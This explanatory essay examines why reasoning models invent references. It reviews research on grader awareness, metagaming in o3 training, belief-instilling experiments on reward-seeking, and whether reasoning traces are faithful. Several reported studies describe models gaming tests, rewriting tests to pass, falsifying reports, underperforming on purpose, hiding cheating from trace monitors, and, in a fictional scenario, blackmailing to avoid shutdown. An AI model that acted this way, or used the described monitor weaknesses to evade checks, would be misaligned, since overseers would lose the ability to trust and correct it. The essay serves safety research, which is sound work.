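OpenAI gives two measures for the monitor in the GPT-5 study, which together are more informative than a single accuracy figure. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The 81% depends on how much of the test set was deceptive, so a larger share of flags could be false in ordinary use, where deception is rarer.

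In the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI lists "fabricating facts or citations" among the kinds of deception it found but gives one combined rate for all of them. The card also describes a conflict much like the one in the brownie conversation. When an image was missing and the prompt required an answer in a specific form, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking tended to give an answer instead of reporting the problem. OpenAI attributes this to the model putting instruction-following ahead of abstaining.

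OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 appeared to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. It warned that the increase may not be real, because removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives and may affect the two models differently.

A future drop in such figures would be just as hard to interpret, because OpenAI has found that models in the GPT-6 Astra class can evade its trace monitors, at least when told to.

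## What do models appear to believe about their graders?

The printed part of o1-preview's brownie trace never mentions a grader. Later models have written about graders often, sometimes guessing at what will score well. If a model supplied invented links because it expected nobody to open them, that would be more direct evidence for the lenient-grader explanation than any rate of fabrication. But a trace that mentions a grader doesn't establish this. A model could:

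- mention a grader in its trace,
- hold a correct belief about what the grader rewards,
- act on its belief, so that a different belief would have led to a different answer, or
- want reward for its own sake, and not as a means to something else.

A model can mention a grader and then ignore it. It can also act on a belief that is false, or one that it never writes down. ("Belief" here only means information that the model holds about its situation and may use.)

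OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, give a simple example in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They asked a version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model mentioned the grader, understood what it rewarded, reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. It apparently acted on what the grader rewarded, but we can't tell why. It may have pursued the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

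### Metagaming during the training of o3

In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move by using knowledge from outside the game. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI borrowed the word in a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They use it for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task as described. For example, a model is metagaming if it reasons about possible hidden tests that the prompt doesn't mention. The reasoning can be wrong about the tests, and it doesn't have to reach a conclusion about whether the model is in training, in a test or in real use.

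Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by staying honest under pressure. The share of samples in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tasks, which test capability, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense, as measured by a monitor that read the traces, rose on both kinds of test.

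Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming. In one test, which gave the model a reason to falsify measurements, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning traces stayed about the same length. The model also didn't become significantly better at distinguishing tests from real use when the researchers asked it directly.

The model's reasoning about the evaluation depended on what was at stake. In one version of a question-and-answer test, the model was told that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. In another version, it was told that scoring below the threshold would block deployment. Over training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. If the model had just been developing a habit of mentioning tests, the increase would probably have appeared in both.

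But the model's beliefs were often confused and sometimes wrong. It used "reward", "grade" and "score" almost interchangeably, and wrote about "watchers" and a "scoreboard" that the tasks didn't mention. In one transcript, it gave the wrong answer when asked whether a question was part of its developers' oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that a model could recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it would score best by obeying every instruction.

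The rate of successful reward hacking also stayed very low across all the training tasks in this period, even as the model talked more about graders. In a test where the model could misreport its survey answers, it considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward, but its misaligned actions did not change significantly on net. In many of the other alignment tests, however, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high.

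Safety training then had very different effects across tests. The table compares the model at the end of capability training with the o3 that OpenAI released.

| Test | Samples with metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying measurements | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Coding task that can't be done | 62.1% → 58.3% | not given |
| Doing badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

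The apparent success in the first row could mean that the model learned to behave honestly for the intended reasons, or that it just learned to stop writing about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart.

Written metagaming is very rare in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. So when someone asks ChatGPT for references, its reasoning trace will almost never discuss a grader. If beliefs about graders affect invented references, they must usually do so without appearing in the trace.

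Critics have objected that the definition of metagaming doesn't clearly separate it from ordinary comprehension. A model receives only text, and a capable one will use any clue about where the text came from, so noticing that a prompt reads like an exam question could count as either. This matters little for the rise from 2% to 20.6%, which is based on explicit statements about alignment tests, but it makes the wider rates harder to interpret.

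### Awareness and behaviour in GPT-5

Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5, a released model, reasoned in 48% of samples about how the task would be graded and what would earn or lose credit. In 14%, it recognised that the test was about alignment. One remark was enough for a sample to count, however long the trace.

The share of samples with reasoning about grading was higher, at 72.4%, among those in which GPT-5 acted deceptively. This correlation doesn't establish that thinking about graders leads to deception. Apollo Research first reported that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised an alignment test, and took this as a sign that knowing about the test made the model behave better. After improving its measurements, it found that differences between the tests explained that correlation.

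For example, suppose a model recognises one test half the time and never deceives in it. It never recognises a second test, and deceives in that one a tenth of the time. Pooling the two tests would link recognition with honesty, even though recognition made no difference in either. In Apollo Research's 3,110 samples, the pooled correlation between recognition and deception was only −0.051. Most individual tests showed no significant relationship, and one showed a positive correlation of 0.271, perhaps because the model reasoned more deeply about the ethical conflict when it was about to break a rule. The 72.4% could have a similar explanation, since some tests may prompt both more deception and more thought about scoring.

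### Signs of graders in a model's activations

As a model processes text, it represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations. Anthropic has a tool, called a natural language autoencoder, that turns activations into short English descriptions. One part, the activation verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and another estimates the original numbers from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that make these estimates accurate.

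A good description must therefore contain information about the activation, but parts of it may still be false, and Anthropic warns that the tool can hallucinate. Even an accurate description only shows that the model associates its situation with a concept such as grading, not that it is reasoning about that concept or acting on it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports two training episodes in which the descriptions referred to graders but the model's own text did not. In one, the model used a method the task had ruled out and left a false sign that it had complied, while the descriptions referred to possible checks. In the other, it broke a rule about test files and didn't mention this in its final report. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens.

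In the second case, the prompt had told the model that most of its reward would come from passing certain tests, so some representation of a grader is unsurprising. Anthropic also looked for grader awareness with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recognisable concepts, and found none. It trusted the verbalizer anyway because the signal appeared at so many tokens. Anthropic calls the phenomenon rare and did not test whether it affected the model's behaviour in either case.

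In June 2026, Anthropic went further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It studied a different version of the model than it released. It took 50 random tokens from each coding episode, generated a description for each token, and had a Claude model judge whether the episode showed awareness of a grader that the text didn't mention. Such episodes counted as "nominal" if the model being studied only registered that a grader existed, or "exploitative" if it seemed to consider how the grader would interpret its actions.

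Most cases were nominal. Exploitative cases occurred almost entirely in training tasks that Anthropic considered at high risk of grader exploitation because of their prompts and scoring. According to a blog summary by Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of episodes in those tasks showed hidden grader awareness, and 6% were exploitative. Nominal and exploitative cases both became more common over training. A monitor that read only the written reasoning also flagged more episodes over time, but far fewer than the verbalizer did.

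Anthropic checked the result with a simpler method, recording the model's activations on a sentence about an assistant writing code, then on the same sentence with an added mention of training and a grader. The difference between the two gives a direction that should correspond to grader awareness. Activations from episodes that the verbalizer had flagged lay further along this direction than activations from unflagged episodes, though the sparse autoencoder again found nothing.

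Anthropic used the same directions to test whether grader awareness affects behaviour. While the model worked on high-risk tasks, Anthropic pushed its activations away from grader awareness and counted how often the model presented minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct, or declared that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common, and the model's reward for behaviour also fell. As a control, Anthropic used a direction from two sentences about a train arriving and leaving.

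So this version of the model did act on its awareness of graders, at least in how it presented its work. The intervention had little effect on the solutions and produced no striking increase in misbehaviour. Grader awareness was not the only cause of these habits. When Anthropic made training prompts look more like real use, the habits became less common, but grader awareness fell only modestly. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside the company.

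Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers the model's written reasoning. A Claude model searched the training transcripts for references to graders that the prompts hadn't mentioned. It found them in most of the longer agentic coding episodes. The rate was already this high when reinforcement learning began and changed little afterwards, unlike in o3's training. The model may have learned to expect graders earlier, from pretraining text about how AI systems are trained or from example answers.

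The rate was only about 5% in training tasks related to alignment. Anthropic also reports that the rate at which the model successfully cheated in training was about as low as any recent Claude model's, or lower. A model can evidently write about graders often and still rarely cheat.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that the model appeared to recognise the test internally and to let this shape a choice in 43% of Anthropic's automated safety tests, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour. Without that, a reader can't tell how much to discount the test results.

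### Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs

We can measure the effect of a belief by changing it, most simply by telling the model something new, and seeing whether the behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a prompt stating that the task was part of a benchmark of how AI agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one unusual task, and the line may have reminded the model to behave well without changing what it expected a grader to reward.

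Another problem with stating the grader's preference in the prompt is that a model may not believe it. When Højmark and colleagues tried prompts in which the grader and the user wanted different things, GPT-5.5 treated one of these prompts as a test and wrote the code that the user would prefer. This result doesn't show what it would have done if it had believed the statement.

They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), describes the method:

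1. Write an account of a fictional world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Have a language model turn this into about 4,600 documents for each party, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents in which the two parties have swapped preferences.
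4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare what they do.

The documents describe only what each party rewards or wants. If they had also shown AI models acting accordingly, the copies might just have imitated those models.

The second party is there because a belief about one party can spread to others. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After it learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns graders like something may infer that users like it too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences makes the model choose between them.

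The measure of reward-seeking is

grader gap = rate of X when the grader wants X and the other party doesn't − rate of X when the other party wants X and the grader doesn't.

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties, 100 percentage points for one that always does what it believes the grader wants, and −100 for one that always sides with the other party.

For X, Højmark and colleagues mostly used coding choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, or to build a list in one line (a "comprehension") or in a loop. The other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. They included EU law as a control, because a model has little reason to base a choice of quotation marks on it.

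Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, after training one to please users, one to please graders and one to please leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership copies, but the user copy leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this mainly to weak training of that copy, since the original model already favoured the grader.

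### What the experiment found

The main experiment used four saved versions, or checkpoints, from the o3 training run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three coding choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader gap grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, regardless of which party the grader conflicted with. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership. The grader gap grew clearly on the short Python tasks and on one set of tasks with a restricted tool, but its growth was smaller and less consistent on two of the other main sets.

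Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a tool, then do a coding task that it could finish only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, with about 300 samples per figure.

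| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. In a second test, where the model could falsify a report to avoid bad consequences, the belief again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

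The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing didn't make it less honest, but it became much more honest after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. This would make sense if the model already expected graders to reward finished tasks, as most graders of code do. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies somewhat more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted honesty.

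They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where cheating earned reward. The table gives the average grader gap for comprehensions on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention the kinds of cheating these models had learned, so the models' greater sensitivity suggests that training had taught them something more general than a few tricks. Redwood Research had separately noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5, which is consistent with the table.

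These experiments show models acting on beliefs about a grader, even when another party openly wants the opposite. They can't show that models' own beliefs are correct, because the researchers taught the models false beliefs. They also don't show that a model wants reward for its own sake, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking so that it leaves that question open.

The results also suggest that counting mentions of graders can underestimate how much graders affect a model's behavior. In a separate set of tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

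### Objections to the experiment

Højmark and colleagues raise several of the objections themselves. The rise over training comes from a single run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training method many times before they got reliable results, so if the method found no gap in a new model, the documents might be the reason. Training on about 20 million tokens of fiction may also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to graders, and the researchers didn't compare them broadly with the originals.

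Later checkpoints might also have absorbed the documents better. The flat gaps between other parties don't rule this out, because better absorption would magnify a model's existing slight lean towards the grader but leave a gap of zero between users and leadership unchanged. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations separately and concluded that none adequately accounted for the change.

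Critics have also questioned whether the tests compared the grader's influence with the developer's fairly. A company policy on quotation marks is strange enough that a model might give it little weight, and the o3 checkpoints had not yet had the safety training that might have taught them to put their developer first. The honesty test partly answers the first objection, since OpenAI's leadership could plausibly demand honesty. On the second, gpt-oss-120b had gone through safety training and still leaned towards the grader, though less than the version Redwood Research trained to cheat.

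Some critics raise an objection that matters more for invented references. They accept that models in tests like these adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but argue that many everyday faults look more like reflexes, which once earned reward and now appear whether or not anyone would reward them, even when the user has asked the model to stop. Consistent with this, Højmark and colleagues note in defining their terms that a model can reliably do what earns reward without having any concept of reward. A lenient grader could therefore have strengthened the habit of inventing links in a model that has no beliefs about whether graders open them.

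### How the design could test citations

The same method could show whether models invent references because of what they expect a grader to check. One copy of a model would learn from documents that graders open every link and look up every reference. The other would learn that graders judge references by appearance. Neither would have a search tool, both would get the same requests for papers on obscure subjects, and both could decline. The result would be

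citation gap = share of answers with an invented reference when the model believes nobody checks − the same share when it believes graders check.

With 300 requests per copy, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between, say, 30% and 20%.

The documents would need more care than those about quotation marks. Swapping the users' preferences wouldn't work, because nobody would believe that users want links that don't open. Both sets of documents should state that users want real sources. Otherwise, the copy that expects no checks could conclude that users don't mind fake ones.

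They should also state how a failed reference and declining to give one each affect the score. If neither changes the score, a model that acts only to maximize its score should guess under either belief, as in the exam that Kalai and colleagues describe.

Documents about checking links may make any model more careful, just as documents about honesty seem to have done. A second pair of copies could serve as a control. One would learn that a library association with no influence on training checks chatbots' references, and the other would learn that it doesn't. If the gap between them were as large as the original gap, beliefs about grading wouldn't explain the original result. As another control, the researchers should ask for some famous papers, which both copies should recall equally well. If they didn't, the documents would have affected their memory.

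The possible causes of invented references predict different results:

| Why the model invents references | Expected citation gap |
|---|---|
| It can't distinguish them from real ones | About zero |
| Past reward left a habit that doesn't depend on beliefs about graders | About zero |
| It supplies what it expects the grader to accept | Above zero |

This experiment apparently has not been done. Højmark and colleagues tested coding style and honesty, not references. Naboulsi changed the prompt and Goyal changed the reward, but neither changed what a model believed about its grader. Kalai and colleagues came close by telling models how their answers would be scored, but they did so in the prompt and for short factual questions.

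A gap of zero wouldn't show that the model's real graders never rewarded fabricated references, because a model can keep a habit after the reward that produced it is gone. A positive gap wouldn't prove that those graders were lenient about references either, since the model may have learned to satisfy graders on programming tasks and then done the same with citations. Researchers at a company could narrow this down by measuring the gap at several checkpoints to see whether it appeared during a stage when graders scored references without looking them up.

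## Can a reasoning trace be trusted as a report of what the model believed?

A trace can mislead a reader by omitting something that influenced the answer or by including sentences that had no influence on it. Researchers call a trace faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer.

When a model invents references, its trace may include reasoning that didn't affect the answer or leave out reasoning that did. The line about "plausible" links in o1-preview's brownie trace, for example, may have had no effect on the links the model gave. A model might also invent links because it expects a grader to accept them, and write nothing about this in its trace.

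### Influences that models leave out

*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to assess loan applications. The model wrote out its reasoning and then recommended approval or rejection. It earned the main reward for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, a rule that the prompt didn't mention. The model learned the rule after about 150 training steps. It then followed the rule in about 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but never gave nationality as a reason.

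Instead, its other reasons changed to suit the verdict. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model called the shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a possible sign of financial strain for the American.

The researchers then took 1,200 cases in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, and had the model give a new recommendation based on the old reasoning. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. The written reasoning therefore affected the answer, but it left out why the model argued for that side.

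This was a small chat model, and its earlier training may have discouraged it from openly using nationality. But it also rarely acknowledged most of the other rules it learned, including ones based on age or occupation, which a loan officer could more easily defend. A model could likewise learn to invent references while discussing only relevance and formatting in its traces.

Models are more open about influences that appear in the prompt. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Whenever a model switched to the hinted answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model's trace acknowledged relying on the hint. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young also tried a method that searched for key phrases and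 sent unclear cases to three other models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
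| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap between the columns shows how much the results depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Some answer changes may also have been unrelated to the hint, which would make the models look less open than they are. But by either method, models failed to acknowledge the grader hint in about a fifth of the cases where it seemed to change their answer.

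We might expect traces to be more complete when the model needs them to reach the answer. If it doesn't need the trace, it may settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right answer without a trace. ("Chain of thought", or CoT, is another name for a reasoning trace.) They estimated how often a detail in the prompt had mattered:

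minimum share influenced = (success rate with the detail − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with the detail.

If a model makes the right diagnosis 50% of the time when it is told the patient's sex and 40% when it isn't, at least a fifth of its right diagnoses depended on that detail. On a hard medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and a clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence.

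Larger and newer models also omit influences from their traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which researchers changed something in the prompt and a monitor used the trace to judge whether the change had affected the answer. In a test involving patients' opinions, the change shifted GPT-6 Astra's answers, but its traces contained reasons that looked independent of the change. Across the tests, its traces were usually less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because they were shorter and more often nearly empty.

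### Sentences that do no work

Reinforcement learning can also leave useless sentences in a trace. Training strengthens everything in a high-scoring attempt, so a phrase that often appears in such attempts can become a habit, whether or not it helps. The model may later learn to reach the same answer without the phrase, but if the phrase doesn't lower the score, training doesn't push the model to drop it. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that no longer serve a purpose.

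The loan model seems to be an example. It still mostly followed the nationality rule when a researcher made it answer without writing any reasoning, although the switched applications showed that its reasoning could sway its answers.

The brownie trace could have a similar history. Suppose that in training, o1-preview happened to write a sentence about formatting plausible links before producing neat lists that scored well. Training would have made both the sentence and the lists more likely, and the model could have kept writing the sentence after it stopped helping produce the lists. This is only a possibility, and some researchers doubt the effect is common when training rewards only the answer. A penalty for long traces would probably remove much of the effect.

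In one extreme case, GPT-6 Astra wrote a trace that showed nothing about how it found its answer. OpenAI had asked it a history question and told it to think about anything else in its trace. The model described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, then answered correctly. However, it was following an instruction, and the question may have needed little reasoning.

### How to test whether a sentence matters

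The simplest test is to change a sentence and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly altered the numbers in each step of a trace and measured the model's confidence in its original answer. They did this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too:

score = ½ × (|change in confidence, earlier steps intact| + |change in confidence, earlier steps altered|).

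If changing a step moves the model's confidence by 2 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second, the step scores 0.06. Steps that scored 0.005 or less counted as decorative. These made up about 35% of the steps for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B on a standard set of mathematics problems. This method suits calculations, but a plan to write plausible links has no numbers to alter.

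Deleting the sentence is another option, but a sentence can matter even if deleting it changes nothing, because the trace may contain the same information elsewhere. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), researchers learned little from altering or removing single steps, which they attribute to this redundancy.

Cutting a reasoning trace short can reveal an influence that the trace never mentions. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on math problems whose answers appeared in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers. One model had to count certain triangles in a cube. It reached −20, wrote that it had re-evaluated, and gave 24, which was the problem number. When the researchers stopped the trace early and forced an answer, the model could already give 24. In one experiment, this method identified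 cheating almost perfectly, much better than a model that read the full traces.

The most direct test for a sentence like the one about plausible links is resampling. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, do this as follows:

1. Stop the trace just before the sentence.
2. Have the model continue from there many times.
3. Keep the continuations in which the sentence's meaning never appears, resampling again if it comes back later.
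4. Compare their outcomes with those that follow the original sentence.

The third step matters because the model may write the same thing in other words, a problem that *Thought Anchors* (2025) also describes. Resampling also avoids a weakness of edits made by hand, which can make reasoning look less important than it is. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that the model wouldn't have written at that point, the sentences often had little effect on its output.

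One test of the method used a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. Some traces contained sentences that looked like motives, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences were easy to remove, and doing so had almost no effect on the decision. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

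Macar and colleagues also studied cases where a hint influenced a trace that never mentioned it. They copied the start of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Looking for a single revealing sentence wouldn't have exposed the hint's influence, because the hint had slightly biased many ordinary sentences.

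A trace could also carry information in a hidden code. Researchers test for this by rewording the trace and checking whether the model does worse. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-6 Astra could hide necessary reasoning in unrelated text. But *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes results from a full set of faithfulness tests.

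### What happens when training scores the trace

Traces can be misleading even if training scores only the answers, and scoring the traces too can make them more misleading. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports an OpenAI experiment on coding tasks in which a model could cheat by changing the tests. The model's plans appeared openly in its traces, and halfway through training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces caught nearly all the cheating.

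The researchers then trained another model that earned reward only if its code passed the tests and the monitor flagged nothing in its trace. This model cheated less and solved more tasks honestly, but it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one trace, the model considered several sensible ways to fix the code, then rewrote a test so that it would pass.

Attempts that cheated without mentioning it earned full reward, so training strengthened them, and the model didn't need to decide to hide anything. A developer who penalised the words "I'll make up a link" but never opened the links could likewise end up with a model that fabricates references without mentioning it in its traces.

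Developers have also scored traces by accident. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen the traces of recent models during reinforcement learning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in the relevant training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear effect on the grader's scores, and monitors could still infer the model's behaviour from its traces about as well as before.

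Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but pointed out that these measurements could miss rare statements disappearing. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected traces, and the grader marked down only those, the penalty would apply to 15 attempts in a million. With enough training, the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal, while the overall measurements stayed the same. Rare remarks about whether anyone checks links could disappear in the same way.

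Anthropic made a similar mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's traces to the reward function. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

Demski and Sahil's explanation of o1's invented links assumes that the grader had no access to the traces. These incidents involved later models, so they don't contradict that assumption, but they show that a company can be wrong about what its own graders can access.

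Other training choices affect traces too. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour wrote misleading traces when it cheated, while the one trained without the penalty cheated openly. With only two runs, the difference could have another cause.

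Training can also make traces more informative. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) first taught a model to acknowledge hints, then rewarded it through reinforcement learning for following hints to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of its responses exploited a hint without acknowledging it, compared with 88% for a model that had not been taught to acknowledge them.

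### What a plan to write "plausible" links would have to show

Suppose a model without search access plans in its reasoning trace to format plausible links, then gives fake ones. To treat this as a sign of a belief about a grader, we would need evidence that the plan affected the answer, that "plausible" meant fake, and that the model expected a grader to accept the links.

Resampling could show whether a plan to fabricate links, written in the reasoning trace, affected the output. Suppose the model gives fake links in 90 of 100 continuations that include the plan. If it also does so in 85 of 100 without the plan, the plan had very little effect. If it does so in only 30, the plan had a large effect.

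The continuations could also help clarify what "plausible" meant. Gwern Branwen's reading is that o1-preview was offering its best guesses. That reading would be more likely if the model often wrote at the same point that it would give the addresses it remembered, and less likely if it often wrote that it would make some up.

Even if a plan to write fake links clearly affected the answer, it wouldn't show why the model made that plan. The model might have been trying to give the user the list they asked for, or repeating a habit from training. A sentence such as "nobody will check these" would suggest a motive more strongly, but it could have as little effect on the answer as the sentences about survival had in the blackmail scenario. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI acknowledges that when its monitor reads a trace and judges that thoughts about oversight led to an action, this judgement is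 "not causal". Showing a cause would require changing what the model believes about its grader and seeing whether it invents fewer references, as in the experiment proposed in the previous section.

A single trace can't meet this standard. Bürger and colleagues say their own method has the same limit: it can show that a detail influenced at least 19% of answers, but it can't identify which ones. To meet the standard, someone would have had to resample many traces like the brownie one, which only OpenAI had access to.

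A trace can still be a useful warning even if it is a poor explanation. In Baker and colleagues' study of a more advanced model, a monitor that could read the traces caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only the model's actions and output. If a trace contains a plan to write plausible links, that may be good evidence that the links are fake, whether or not the plan led the model to write them.

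### Why silence is weak evidence of an honest mistake

A trace that mentions neither a grader nor making anything up might seem to show that the model made an honest mistake. How much it shows depends on how often a model that was acting on a belief about its grader would write that belief down. If it would do so in a share m of its traces, and a model making an honest mistake never would, then

odds of an honest mistake after silence = odds before ÷ (1 − m).

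The experiments above suggest very different values for m.

| Evidence for m | m | Silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about a grader in the prompt (Young) | 77.7% | 4.5 |
| Hints exploited after ordinary reinforcement learning (Turpin and colleagues) | 10% | 1.1 |
| Nationality rule learned in training (the loan model) | 0% | 1.0 |

A belief that graders don't open links would usually come from training rather than the prompt, so the last two rows are probably closer. Written reasoning about graders is also very rare in ordinary ChatGPT use, which suggests that its absence from a trace is normal whatever the cause. If graders have scored the traces, that absence may be even weaker evidence that the model lacked the belief.

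The calculation also leaves out a model that invents references from habit, without any belief about graders. Its traces wouldn't mention such a belief either, so the lack of a mention can't be used to tell a habit that training rewarded from an honest mistake.

Questioning the model afterwards, as Agrawal and colleagues did, would provide better evidence. If it consistently says an invented paper is real, it probably couldn't tell the paper was fake.
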